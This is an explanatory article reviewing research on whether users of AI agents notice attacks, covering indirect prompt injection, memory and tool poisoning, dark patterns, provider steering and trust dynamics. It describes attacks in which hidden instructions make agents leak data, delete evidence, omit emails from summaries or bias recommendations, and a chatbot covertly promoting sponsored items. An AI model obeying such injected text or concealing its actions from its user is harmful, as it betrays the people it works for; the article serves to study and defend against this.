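# User trust in AI agents and the failure to notice attacks on them

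## Agents, attacks on agents, and the meaning of trust

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. People give agents work they would otherwise do themselves, such as answering mail, screening job applications or changing code. An agent reads material that strangers wrote and acts with its user's permissions, so someone who controls part of that material can sometimes turn the agent against its user. Security researchers have mostly studied how attackers do this and how software can prevent it. Research on whether users would notice is young, and it borrows much of its vocabulary from older studies of how pilots and doctors supervise automatic equipment. In one early study, *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents under attack, and only 8.6% of them noticed.

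### How an agent works

An agent works in a loop. The model receives a goal, plans a first step and calls a tool, which is outside software that fetches information or changes something. The model then reads the tool's result and chooses the next step, and the cycle repeats until the goal is met or the agent needs its user. Li and colleagues also include a memory, made up of the text the model has in front of it during the task and a long-term store that the agent can search in later tasks. According to OWASP, an open community that publishes guidance on software security, agents may also split a large task into smaller goals and review their earlier steps before going on.

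Suppose a user asks an agent to answer the morning's email. The agent lists the inbox and opens the first message, in which a client asks to move a meeting. It checks the calendar, finds a free hour, drafts and sends a reply, and opens the next message. Half an hour later it reports that it has answered eight messages and left two for the user. The user has written one sentence and read one paragraph, while the agent may have made dozens of tool calls. The user knows about those calls only from the agent's own account or from a log, if the product keeps one.

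### Three routes of attack

The best-studied attack on agents is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page, a document or an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Li and colleagues describe a malicious email that makes a mail agent secretly send out sensitive data and then delete the evidence. In another of their examples, a hidden note in a résumé biases an agent's advice about whom to hire. These attacks would look quite different to a user, because the mail agent does something the user didn't request, which could leave a trace, while the hiring agent performs the requested task and only its answer is wrong.

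An attacker can also use a memory attack, which plants false or misleading material in the agent's long-term memory. The agent may retrieve this material and treat it as knowledge long after the attack, so the harm can be delayed. For example, if the mail agent's memory held a false note about a supplier's bank details, the agent could include those details in a reply about an invoice, even if every message in the inbox that day was genuine.

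Tool attacks interfere with the tools an agent uses to act. The attacker may alter a tool's code, the values the agent passes to it, or the written description the model uses to learn what the tool is for. The agent may reason soundly throughout while the tool does something the agent did not intend.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists a known case of each kind of attack. In EchoLeak, hidden prompts made an assistant leak data silently. The Gemini Memory Attack is the example for memory, and the GitHub MCP exploit is the example for poisoned components. MCP is the protocol through which agents connect to outside tools. Users assume, though they rarely say so, that the agent is reading genuine information, that it remembers correctly, and that its tools do what they appear to do. Each kind of attack makes one of these assumptions false.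 A compromised agent is one whose inputs, memory or tools an attacker has altered so that it serves the attacker.

### Why delegation differs from phishing

Li and colleagues use the term "agent-mediated deception" for cases in which a compromised agent misleads the person it works for. They contrast it with phishing, in which an attacker writes to the victim directly and must persuade them to click, pay or type a password. Because a phishing message is unsolicited and comes from outside, its recipient has some reason to inspect it, and most security training teaches people how.

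A user who delegates a task, by contrast, started the exchange, chose the agent and wants the job finished. In the paper's phrase, the user's question shifts from "Is this safe?" to "Is this done?" The agent reads the attacker's text, and the user may see only the agent's output. The user may therefore never see the clues that give a phishing message away, such as odd wording or an unfamiliar sender address.

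This is a conceptual argument, and it probably makes ordinary email users sound more suspicious than they often are. Its second half seems stronger, because even a wary user cannot inspect a message that the agent has already processed unless they go back to the original.

### Trust, reliance and calibrated trust

People use "trust" in everyday speech to mean both what they believe about an agent and what they do with its work. Automation researchers separate the two, following a 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See. They define trust as an attitude, the belief that the agent will do the task properly, and measure it with questionnaires. Reliance means acting on the agent's work without checking it, a behaviour that an observer can record. A person can distrust an agent and still rely on it because they lack the time or knowledge to check its work.

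What people say about relying on automation can differ greatly from what they do, so a questionnaire alone can make them look more careful than they are. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the engine alert system falsely reported a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, although the experimenters had reminded them before the flight that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

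Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's actual reliability, and appropriate reliance depends on that match. High or low trust is therefore not a fault in itself. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises human factors research as distinguishing misuse of automation, which is over-reliance, from disuse, which often follows false alarms.

Attacks make it harder to calibrate trust, because an agent's reliability then varies with who has had access to its inputs. An agent that handles nearly all mail correctly may deserve little trust on the one message an attacker wrote for it, and its long record of good work doesn't show how it will handle that message. The useful standard is therefore reliability in the situation at hand. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of agents, adds that people may trust an untrustworthy system or refuse to trust a trustworthy one,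 and that an attacker may be shaping the impressions they base their judgment on.

### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias means relying on an automated system's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the mail agent forwards a contract, leaves this out of its summary, and the user never finds out. In a commission error, a person follows the system when it is wrong, either without checking other available information or despite it, as when a user pays a false invoice on the agent's recommendation.

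*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the standard demonstration, a flight simulation, and *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the research programme, gives the details. Eighty students took part, one at a time. Their most demanding task was to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick. Meanwhile, they had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or whenever a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them how to respond, and the other half had no aid. The experimenters warned the group with the aid that it could miss events or give faulty information, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

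Each student met 100 events over eight trials. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong directive on six others.

| Average per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong directives followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | no directives given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
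| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The percentages in the table match those Aviation Today took from the published paper. Skitka's discussion reports 65% accuracy for the aided group on the six unannounced events, which implies a 35% miss rate. That looks like a mistake, since the group's overall score of 88.67 requires an average of 2.44 misses. Misses were also scored leniently, because any button press, even a wrong one, counted as noticing the event.

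So the aid made people much worse at catching its failures but somewhat better at the job as a whole. Similarly, someone who switches to an agent may benefit from it every day and lose out only on the rare occasions when it fails.

The students underestimated the aid. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events and gave the right directive about 82% of the time, when both figures were 94%. They still followed most of its wrong directives. Those who thought it gave more bad directives tended to follow fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). The correlations were stronger, and positive, between following bad directives and believing that the aid made them more accurate (0.59) or let them off-load responsibility for the task (0.66). These correlations come from 39 people who filled in a questionnaire after the trials, so they cannot show whether the attitudes or the errors came first.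 They do suggest that thinking an aid is reliable is different from being willing to leave a task to it, and that a trust questionnaire should ask about both.

Complacency is a narrower idea than automation bias. It means monitoring an automated system less than its chance of failure warrants. Automation bias concerns what a person bases a decision on, so it can occur even in someone who monitors the system closely. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of programmers who use coding agents, describes a developer who had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month before. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," he reported, while admitting that he was no judge of Go. It seems wrong to call him complacent, because he did monitor the agent, but he had no standard of his own to check its work against.

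The flight simulation recorded responses but not where people looked, so it cannot fully separate the two. A student who followed a false directive may have ignored the gauge, or may have read it and believed the aid instead. Skitka's group designed later studies to tell these explanations apart. In a review of omission errors with alerting systems, Alberdi (2009) points out that the difference has practical consequences. The word "over-reliance" already suggests a cause, and it leads organisations towards training and new procedures, which do not address every reason why people miss things.

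### Where a user could notice

An anomaly is anything in an agent's plan, actions or output that a user could recognise as a sign of error or attack.

The first is the plan, if the agent shows one before it starts. In the email example, the plan would list the inbox, the calendar and the replies, and it would look normal because the agent has not yet opened the hostile message. A corrupted memory, however, can distort the plan from the start.

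The agent's actions come next. If the agent forwards a contract to an unknown address, that step may appear in a log, on the screen as it happens, or in an approval prompt, where the agent asks permission before acting. This is often the user's last chance to prevent the harm, but the user is likely to be busy with something else, having delegated the task to free up time.

The result comes last. It includes the agent's closing summary, the replies it wrote, and any changes it made to the mailbox. The user has time to examine these, but a compromised agent may write a summary that hides the attack. Checking the sent folder is more informative than rereading the summary, though it won't reveal a message the agent has deleted.

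Users gain little from a chance to notice an attack if they cannot use it. *Accountable partial understanding* makes human involvement conditional on the person having the authority, evidence, time and interface to act meaningfully. The developer who could not judge Go had the time, the interface and all the evidence, but could not evaluate that evidence.

### How OWASP classifies the problem

In December 2025 OWASP published a list of the ten most critical risks for agentic applications, crediting input from more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies (OWASP, 2025). The ninth entry, ASI09, names this problem "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation". Sotiropoulos and colleagues, who helped to lead the work, summarize the entry in the post that launched the list, writing that confident, polished explanations misled human operators into approving harmful actions.

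People who apply the category define it differently. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which sorted 451 incident records by OWASP's headings, assigns ASI09 when a human over-relies on deceptive or incorrect output "and takes the consequential action", so an agent's honest mistake can qualify without an attacker. Velida's developer guide to ASI09, *Preventing Human-Agent Trust Exploitation in AI Agents*, likewise considers unintentional over-trust the bigger risk for an agent that reports on health data. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on one widely discussed agent program, requires an adversary, but it also includes cases where an agent deletes files or sends bulk messages without asking anyone, which involve no human approval to exploit.

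The definition determines which attacks count. The registry's rule puts the résumé attack under ASI09, because a manager reads the agent's advice and makes the hire. The attack in which the mail agent copies data and erases the trace belongs under ASI01, "Agent Goal Hijack", because the user takes no action. A count of ASI09 incidents under that rule would therefore leave out many cases in which a user might have noticed an attack but did not.

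## What an attack on an agent leaves for the user to see

In one scenario from a public hacking competition, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. An attacker has hidden instructions in a fake marketing email, telling the agent to mark another message, about an important deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. The agent does both, and the user receives a tidy summary of everything else. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes this scenario and the competition, in which 464 people attacked agents built on 13 language models.

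### From the altered email to the user's screen

The hidden instructions are in the marketing email, which the user is unlikely to open. When the agent reads the email, the text goes into the agent's log. Some products also display the model's reasoning at this point, although the leading developers typically do not show users the raw version.

Next, the agent marks the deadline message as read. This leaves a line in the log and a small change in the inbox, but neither looks odd because mail agents routinely do this. The organisers deliberately picked harmful actions that resembled the agent's ordinary work. Finally, the user reads the summary. Every sentence in it may be true, and the only sign of the attack is what the summary leaves out.

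In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no clue to it. Dziemian and colleagues argue that users tend to look only at the final reply, and that logs are too long and complex for people to inspect. That is plausible, but the competition did not test it, because an automated judge rather than a user decided whether a reply revealed the attack. By that standard, concealment often failed. The share of completed harmful actions that also passed the check on the final reply ranged from about 24% for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many of the other replies presumably contained something a careful reader could have questioned, but it is hard to say how many, since some scenarios also checked for other things, such as whether the reply misled the user about what the agent had done.

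### Three kinds of trace

Attacks on agents fall into three groups according to where a user could find evidence of them.

| Kind of attack | Example | Where the trace is | What the user needs in order to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoiled result: the answer itself serves the attacker | A hidden note in a résumé biases an agent's hiring advice | In the answer | An independent idea of what a good answer would be |
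| Piggyback attack: the agent finishes the task and also does something for the attacker | An agent completes a booking form and leaves a paid membership switched on | On a page, form or receipt that belongs to the task | A look at the details after the task seems done |
| Log-only attack: the agent acts outside anything the user normally looks at | An agent sends private data to a stranger | In a log or a sent message | A reason to look there, and a record that the attacker has not deleted |

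Users miss different attacks for different reasons. A manager who reads an agent's biased hiring advice has the whole answer in front of them, but may read it carefully and still miss the bias because they have nothing to compare it with. Paying more attention probably wouldn't help much. The manager would need to read the résumés themselves, which is the work they delegated.

The user in the booking example can compare the result with their request, since they know they never asked for a membership. Failing to notice the membership is closer to ordinary inattention, but it is understandable because the booking has gone through and the user has little reason to keep looking.

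A user who misses an attack that appears only in the agent's log does not seem inattentive, since nothing on the screen would prompt anyone to open the log. It may be fair to expect a responsible user to check the log after a large payment. But checking it for a daily mail summary could take as long as reading the mail, so the product's designers, who decide what the user sees, seem more responsible than the user for the missed attack.

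These categories depend on the interface as well as the attack, and some attacks fit more than one. The deadline attack makes the summary leave something out, but the only positive evidence of it is in the log and the mailbox. If the agent ended each summary with a list of the messages whose status it had changed, that evidence would be on the user's screen. An overall detection rate, such as the 8.6% that Li and colleagues found, can therefore group people who overlooked evidence with people who were never shown any.

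### Traps that people face without an agent

Piggyback attacks leave evidence on the page, so a user who looked at it might catch them. *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this from a comparison of web agents with people. The researchers took 39 tasks on 19 real websites, such as looking up a flight booking, and altered each page in six ways to make 234 adversarial pages. Six agents attempted all the pages. The researchers also recruited 39 people online, who each did six of the tasks using a fictional person's details. Both the agents and the people were told to protect privacy.

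Five of the alterations were known from earlier research. The sixth, fine-print injection, was new. The researchers put malicious instructions inside a long privacy policy that popped up before the task was complete.

| What the altered page did | Attack success, range across six agents | Attack success, people |
|---|---|---|
| Hid instructions in a privacy policy (fine-print injection) | 18–74% | 90% |
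| Asked for private data irrelevant to the task | 8–77% | 74% |
| Offered a link to a phishing page | 0–38% | 38% |
| Switched on a paid membership by default | 74–100% | 77% (36% in the paper's text) |
| Used emotional language to sell the membership | 0–3% | 69% (67% in the paper's text) |
| Included a link that froze the page | 0–18% | 10% |

The paper gives conflicting human rates for the two membership designs. This matters most for the default membership, because Chen and colleagues use the lower figure to argue that people are warier of defaults than agents are. If the higher figure is right, people did about as badly as the best agent, OpenAI's Operator, and only somewhat better than the others. Operator's rate of 74% is also odd, because the researchers counted only forms submitted with the membership still on, yet Operator completed just 41% of those tasks.

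The fine-print rates for agents and people also measure different things. An agent failed if it carried out the hidden instruction, while a person failed if they accepted the policy and then entered inappropriate data. All but one of the 39 participants accepted the policy, which is unsurprising given how many people skip such notices.

Participants risked nothing of their own, and the instructions deliberately didn't specify which details to enter, so some may have thought an intrusive question was part of the exercise. But they viewed the page without an agent in between, and most of them did what the attacker wanted in at least three of the six conditions. This gives us reason to doubt that a user would catch a piggyback attack just by watching the agent's screen.

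Participants did the tasks themselves and never saw an agent at work. They also rated how willing they would be to hand each task to an agent, once before the tasks began and again after doing that task. Their ratings did not change significantly for any of the six attacks. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of limited awareness of the risks. Elsewhere they attribute the acceptance of malicious policies to "widespread overtrust in agent outputs", although participants had no agent outputs to trust. Someone who noticed nothing had no reason to change their rating, and someone who noticed an attack may have blamed the website. The result suggests that experiencing an attack firsthand does not make people less willing to delegate, but it does not show how they would react to seeing an agent fall for one.

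### How often injections still succeed

The agents' rates in this study are out of date because the agents ran on models from 2024 and early 2025. In the hacking competition, which used mostly 2025 models, between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for a single exchange, because attackers could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for.

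The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's 2026 figures for its model Claude Opus 5. In a test by Gray Swan, the security firm that hosted the competition, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Across 129 browser scenarios, the rate was zero.

Such figures depend heavily on which safeguards are running, who is attacking, and how the attack arrives. VentureBeat reports that attackers hijacked the browser agent built on Opus 4.8 about 31% of the time before safeguards engaged. OpenAI tested an automated attacker, GPT-Red, against its GPT-5.1 model in a copy of the competition. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about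 0.05% of direct attacks through chat, but more often when attacks arrived through tools and outside content.

Injections against leading models therefore seem to succeed less often than they used to, at least in tests that developers publish about their own products. These rates measure how well the agent resists attacks, not how many of the successful attacks a user would have noticed.

### Overseeing an agent among manipulative designs

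*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the position of a user who watches an agent work. It studied dark patterns, which are interface designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make. These designs contain no hidden instructions for the agent, but the outcome can resemble a piggyback attack, because the task gets done and the user has also agreed to share data or opened an account.

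The researchers built imitation shopping, social media and video sites, each with one of 16 manipulative designs. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw Operator on the other eight by watching recordings of it, which they could pause. The researchers counted letting the video run as approval and skipping it as disagreement. In an earlier phase, the researchers had tested Operator on the same 16 tasks without a supervisor.

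| Design | Operator without a supervisor | People alone: avoided | People overseeing Operator: avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad defaults | Stopped to ask | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Trick questions | Stopped to ask | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | Stopped to ask | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Hidden information | Stopped to ask | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Forced registration | Stopped to ask | 40.0% | 25.0% |
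| Average of the other 11 designs | Avoided all 11 | 89.9% | 98.4% |

Tang and colleagues write that oversight improved avoidance in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their results show ten improvements, four designs that everyone avoided with or without oversight, and two declines, for forced registration and for misleading claims about what other customers had done. The groups were very small. The forced registration percentages, for instance, fit a drop from four people in ten to three in twelve, which could easily be chance. Participants tended to see compulsory accounts as normal practice, so plausibly a question from the agent did not make them suspicious.

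Much of the overall gain probably came from the agent. Operator avoided eleven of the designs with nobody watching. If the recordings matched that performance, a participant who let them run would also have avoided all eleven, so the rise from 89.9% to 98.4% is weak evidence about human oversight. Those eleven designs account for almost half of the improvement across the 16.

The other five are more informative, because Operator stopped to ask and the participant's answer mattered. Average avoidance on these rose from about 33% to 54%. But here too, Operator had chosen the moment and drawn participants' attention to it. Participants almost always examined an action when Operator asked them to confirm it, and otherwise mostly accepted what it did. Some also avoided a trap without identifying it, because they ended the task when Operator did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through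 the terms and conditions.

Tang and colleagues picked the strongest agent so that oversight would not merely correct an obviously weak one. This was reasonable, but participants probably never saw an agent fall for a trap without asking first. Recordings of the GPT-4o agent, which left the bad default in place, would have tested that case. They would also have been closer to what a compromised agent does, since an attacker would not want the agent to stop and ask.

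People avoided more of the manipulative designs when overseeing the agent than when working alone, but they noticed slightly fewer. When asked whether they had noticed one, they answered no 66% of the time with the agent and 59% of the time alone. Tang and colleagues attribute this to attentional tunnelling, in which a person focuses on the path the agent has chosen and overlooks the rest of the page. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Two others inspected only the browser tab the agent had opened and missed the alternatives in the other tabs.

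The screen layout also made attacks harder to notice. It showed the agent's plan as text beside its live actions, and eight participants described switching between the two and often missing actions. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which left them less attention for the website.

Tunnelling should do the most damage when the agent returns a spoiled result, because the user loses sight of the options they would compare it with. Users have a better chance of noticing piggyback attacks. When a shopping site slipped an extra item into the cart, 70% of the people working alone noticed and removed it. An agent built on Claude 3.7 also noted the duplicate item in its reasoning but proceeded to checkout anyway. A user who read that reasoning could have caught the problem. But no agent's reasoning recognised the manipulation in more than six of the 16 tasks.

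### Providers that steer a recommendation

A seller whose product page an agent reads has an obvious motive to skew the agent's results. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied sellers and other providers who control only the text attached to their own product in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*. In their tests, the provider cannot see the user's data, change the facts about any product or alter the agent's permissions. The provider hides instructions in this text that tell the agent to favour the product, connect it to what the agent knows about the user, and offer help with the next step. The agent itself then finds personal reasons for the user to choose the product, so the provider can influence people it knows nothing about.

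Language models played all the users in this study. With GPT-5 as the agent and six models as users, acceptance of the provider's product rose in every combination the researchers tried. Average acceptance rose from 9.5% to 86.9% in one test environment, from 15.9% to 62.8% in another and from 27.0% to 60.6% in the last. Wang and colleagues caution that these rates are not estimates of how real users would behave.

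Personal reasons accounted for much of the effect. In the environment with the largest effect, simulated users accepted the product 43.8% of the time when the instructions only told the agent to favour it, and 79.9% when the agent also tied it to the user's needs. In a separate replay of 43 proposals, doubling the length of the text raised acceptance only from 55.8% to 60.5%, while a correct match to the user's needs raised it to 90.7%. The simulated users rejected every proposal whose configuration did not match their requirements, regardless of its length.

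A real user in this position would see a recommendation that is relevant, personal and possibly accurate in every detail. To notice the steering, they would have to know what the agent would have recommended without the hidden instructions. Whether the steering leaves the user worse off depends on the task. The product always met the user's core requirements, and in some tasks it was the best option. In others it was weaker on quality and cost, and the steering still sometimes worked.

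*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides the closest evidence from real people. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 regular readers choose a book to keep. With a search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of participants picked one, compared with 61.2% with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to promote those books. The instruction came from the chatbot's operator rather than from an injection, but the user's screen would look much the same either way. The findings on detection therefore probably carry over to attacks better than the size of the effect on choices does.

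Only 22.3% of participants who talked to the persuading chatbot reported any bias, though those who did were usually right about which books it had promoted. Salvi and colleagues combined noticing the bias and identifying the promoted books into one accuracy score, which averaged 17.9%. When they told the chatbot to hide its intent, the score fell to 9.5%, but the chatbot was also less persuasive, with 40.7% of participants choosing a sponsored book, down from 61.2%. An advance warning and visible "Sponsored" labels raised the score to 35.1%, but 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, which was not significantly below the original share.

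Living with the choice might not have alerted participants either. When offered a dollar in place of the book, they kept the book at similar rates whether or not the chatbot had persuaded them. In the groups that had faced persuasion, the share who kept the book dropped by about five percentage points, but only after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored.

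## How trust changes while an agent works

Users trust an agent to some degree before it has done anything, and their trust changes as they see its work. In the email example, someone who has read eight good replies will probably expect the ninth to be good too. Few experiments have changed people's trust and then measured what they noticed, so it is less clear whether this expectation makes them miss an attack.

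### Three layers of trust

Automation researchers commonly divide trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, which varies with personality, culture and age. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as how hard the task is, how busy the person is and what they stand to lose. Learned trust comes from what the person has heard about the system and what they have seen it do.

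A user's general disposition to trust is unlikely to change while an agent works through a morning's email, but learned trust can, because each finished step gives the user new evidence. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) measured how quickly trust changed among 40 people in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway while they could watch videos. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 eight times during each 15-minute drive. In the last drive, the car twice swerved hard into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell by roughly a third after the first swerve. Among participants who experienced the swerves early in that drive, trust began to rise again within seconds of the second swerve and fully recovered before the drive ended.

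The same people had earlier completed one drive in sunshine and one in heavy rain, with slight swerves and part of their pay apparently at stake. Their average trust was 5.72 in sunshine and 3.77 in rain, and the time they spent looking at the video fell from 42% to 27%. Most of this difference looks like situational trust, although they also learned something about the car from the slight swerves.

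People use the same general-purpose agent for very different jobs, and their trust in it can carry over from one job to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The AI's accuracy differed between the three tasks, but when participants rated it 10 points higher at the end of one task, they began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. They then decided whether to accept its output based mainly on how accurate they believed it was.

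Someone who trusts an agent because it corrects grammar well may carry some of that trust over to a task that involves payments, even though skill at grammar is poor evidence that the agent will handle payments well. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) points out that once an agent sends emails or changes files, its user has to judge whether it should have acted at all, as well as whether the output is correct.

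### A formula for learned trust

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat trust as a running estimate of how likely the system is to succeed. In the simplest version of their model, a person starts with *a* imaginary successes and *b* imaginary failures, which stand for their expectations. After *s* real successes and *f* real failures, expected reliability is

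(a + s) / (a + b + s + f)

This is the mean of a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. If *a* and *b* are both 1, the person's estimate starts at one half. The table shows how the estimate changes after a run of clean steps and then one failure.

| Clean steps | Trust before the failure | After a failure that counts as much as a success | After a failure that counts 2.5 times as much |
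|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.7% | 84.6% | 75.9% |
| 50 | 98.1% | 96.2% | 93.6% |
| 150 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 97.7% |

With equal weights, a failure lowers trust by about seven points after 10 clean steps and by less than one point after 150. A user who has seen an agent work well for a long time would barely react to a single odd action, which is reasonable if the action was an ordinary mistake.

The last column uses the full model, in which each success adds a weight *wₛ* to the first count and each failure adds a weight *w_f* to the second. The ratio of 2.5 comes from Guo and Yang's illustrative example and is not an estimate of how people behave. But when they fitted the model to real trust ratings, *w_f* was generally larger than *wₛ*. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) likewise found that failures changed trust more than successes did when 75 people took a memory test with an automated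 aid.

Some of this imbalance arises because someone whose trust is already high has little room to raise it. Even with equal weights for successes and failures, after 10 clean steps another success adds 0.6 points, while a failure takes away about 7. A large drop after a failure therefore does not prove that a person weighs failures more heavily. The fitted weights are better evidence because the formula already accounts for this limit.

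Unequal weights also have a lasting effect. If failures count 2.5 times as much as successes, trust in a system that succeeds 90% of the time eventually settles at 0.9 / (0.9 + 2.5 × 0.1), or about 78%, instead of 90%. Such a user would stay too wary of ordinary errors. Yu et al. (2019) found that people's trust in a simple decision aid came close to its actual accuracy after a series of interactions, so the ratio is probably not as high as 2.5 in every task.

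Biswas and colleagues found that people revised their estimates of the AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities. This is compatible with a strong reaction to failure, because a person can underreact to all evidence and still react more to failures than to successes.

### How well the formula fits

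Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' images for threats. They had help from an automatic detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Each person rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, the model used data from the other 38, that person's first ten ratings, and a new rating every ten trials after that.

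The model's typical error in predicting trust was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. When people gave a new trust rating only every 25 trials, the error rose to 0.085. This is a good fit, but the predictions relied on regular ratings from the people whose trust was being predicted, which an email program doesn't collect.

The model also fits some people better than others. Most participants' trust ratings settled over time, as the formula predicts. Others, whom Guo and Yang call "oscillators", reported trust that swung widely throughout. Four participants reported very low trust almost all the time, whatever the drones did.

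Ebinger and colleagues' results fit the formula less well. The formula implies that a failure reduces trust less after a longer clean record. They gave half their drivers the hard swerves early in the drive and the other half late. Trust fell by 31% in the early group and 35% in the late group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect, but there was no sign that trust fell less after a longer clean record. Trust also recovered faster than the formula predicts. With equal weights, the formula requires 11 more clean steps to make up for a failure that follows 10 clean ones, and 151 for a failure that follows 150.

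One possible explanation is what *Learning From the Slips of Others* calls the "first failure effect", in which the first failure a person sees strongly influences how they deal with the system afterwards. The formula doesn't account for this effect because it treats every failure alike. The researchers had told the drivers that each drive used a different version of the car's software, so the first hard swerve may have felt like a first failure in both groups.

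It also doesn't account for explanations. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) found the same pattern, in which trust rose, dipped after a malfunction, and then recovered. But in one of its two studies, trust did not dip among people who had received fuller information about the system beforehand. If explaining a failure reduces the loss of trust, a compromised agent might keep more of a user's trust by explaining away an odd action, although Kraus et al. studied honest information given in advance.

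Trust can change even when performance stays the same. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments in which people reviewed the output of systems whose accuracy never changed. When the system located objects in images, where answers are clearly right or wrong, participants thought it got worse over time. When the system sorted texts by topic and participants judged which words mattered most, they thought it got better. Much of what agents produce, such as summaries and hiring advice, is closer to the second case, so users may come to think an agent is improving when it isn't.

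### Whether trust causes people to miss failures

If people who trust an agent less turn out to notice more attacks, the reason could be that they are also more careful or better informed. To test whether trust itself causes people to miss anomalies, researchers would have to raise or lower participants' trust at random and then show everyone the same anomaly.

Researchers have more often varied how reliable the automation is. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire on people's tendency towards complacency, cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable. Even then, they detected fewer than people who did the job by hand. These results fit the idea that trust leads people to miss failures, but less reliable automation also gives people more practice in spotting them.

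*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the design needed. Its 45 participants each made five simulated trips home from work in a car that steered and braked itself, but they were responsible for supervising it. The car handled everything for 22 participants, while the other 23 received five alerts per drive that it could not handle the situation and they needed to take over. Late in the fifth drive, the car headed for a construction barricade without slowing down or giving any warning.

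Average trust was 3.54 in the group whose car had handled everything and 3.21 in the other group. In the more trusting group, 19 of the 22 drivers intervened only after passing a speed limit sign that the car had ignored. Eight of those 19 came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and two drivers in the group hit the barricade. Nkusi and colleagues conclude that announcing the car's limits calibrated drivers' trust and improved how they intervened.

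The study can't establish that lower trust made drivers quicker to take control, because the researchers ran the two groups as separate studies several months apart instead of assigning people at random. The group that would meet the announced limits already reported lower trust before its first drive, so experience on the road cannot explain the whole difference in trust. Those drivers had also practised taking control in every drive, which could have made them quicker whatever they believed about the car.

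There is even less evidence from language models. *When AI Persuades* (2026) studied attacks that work through the explanations an AI gives for its answers. People tended to trust the AI less on the next task after a longer run of these attacks (a correlation of −0.28) and more after a longer run of honest explanations (0.32). An attacker who strikes rarely, after a long run of honest explanations, would therefore tend to face a user whose trust is near its peak. However, these correlations are between past experience and trust, and they don't show whether that trust affected people's ability to notice the next attack.

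### A chatbot that turned harmful

Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, staged this situation with a chatbot that gave good advice and then bad advice. They asked 15 people, none of them security professionals, to set up a laptop for working from home with the help of a new security chatbot. Participants made the changes themselves on a virtual Windows machine, without internet access. They believed the study was about the chatbot's usefulness.

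The chatbot gave mostly sound advice on the first three tasks. The researchers then secretly switched, for the last two, to a version they had trained to give harmful advice and support it with plausible reasons. The order of the topics varied, so different people received harmful advice on different subjects.

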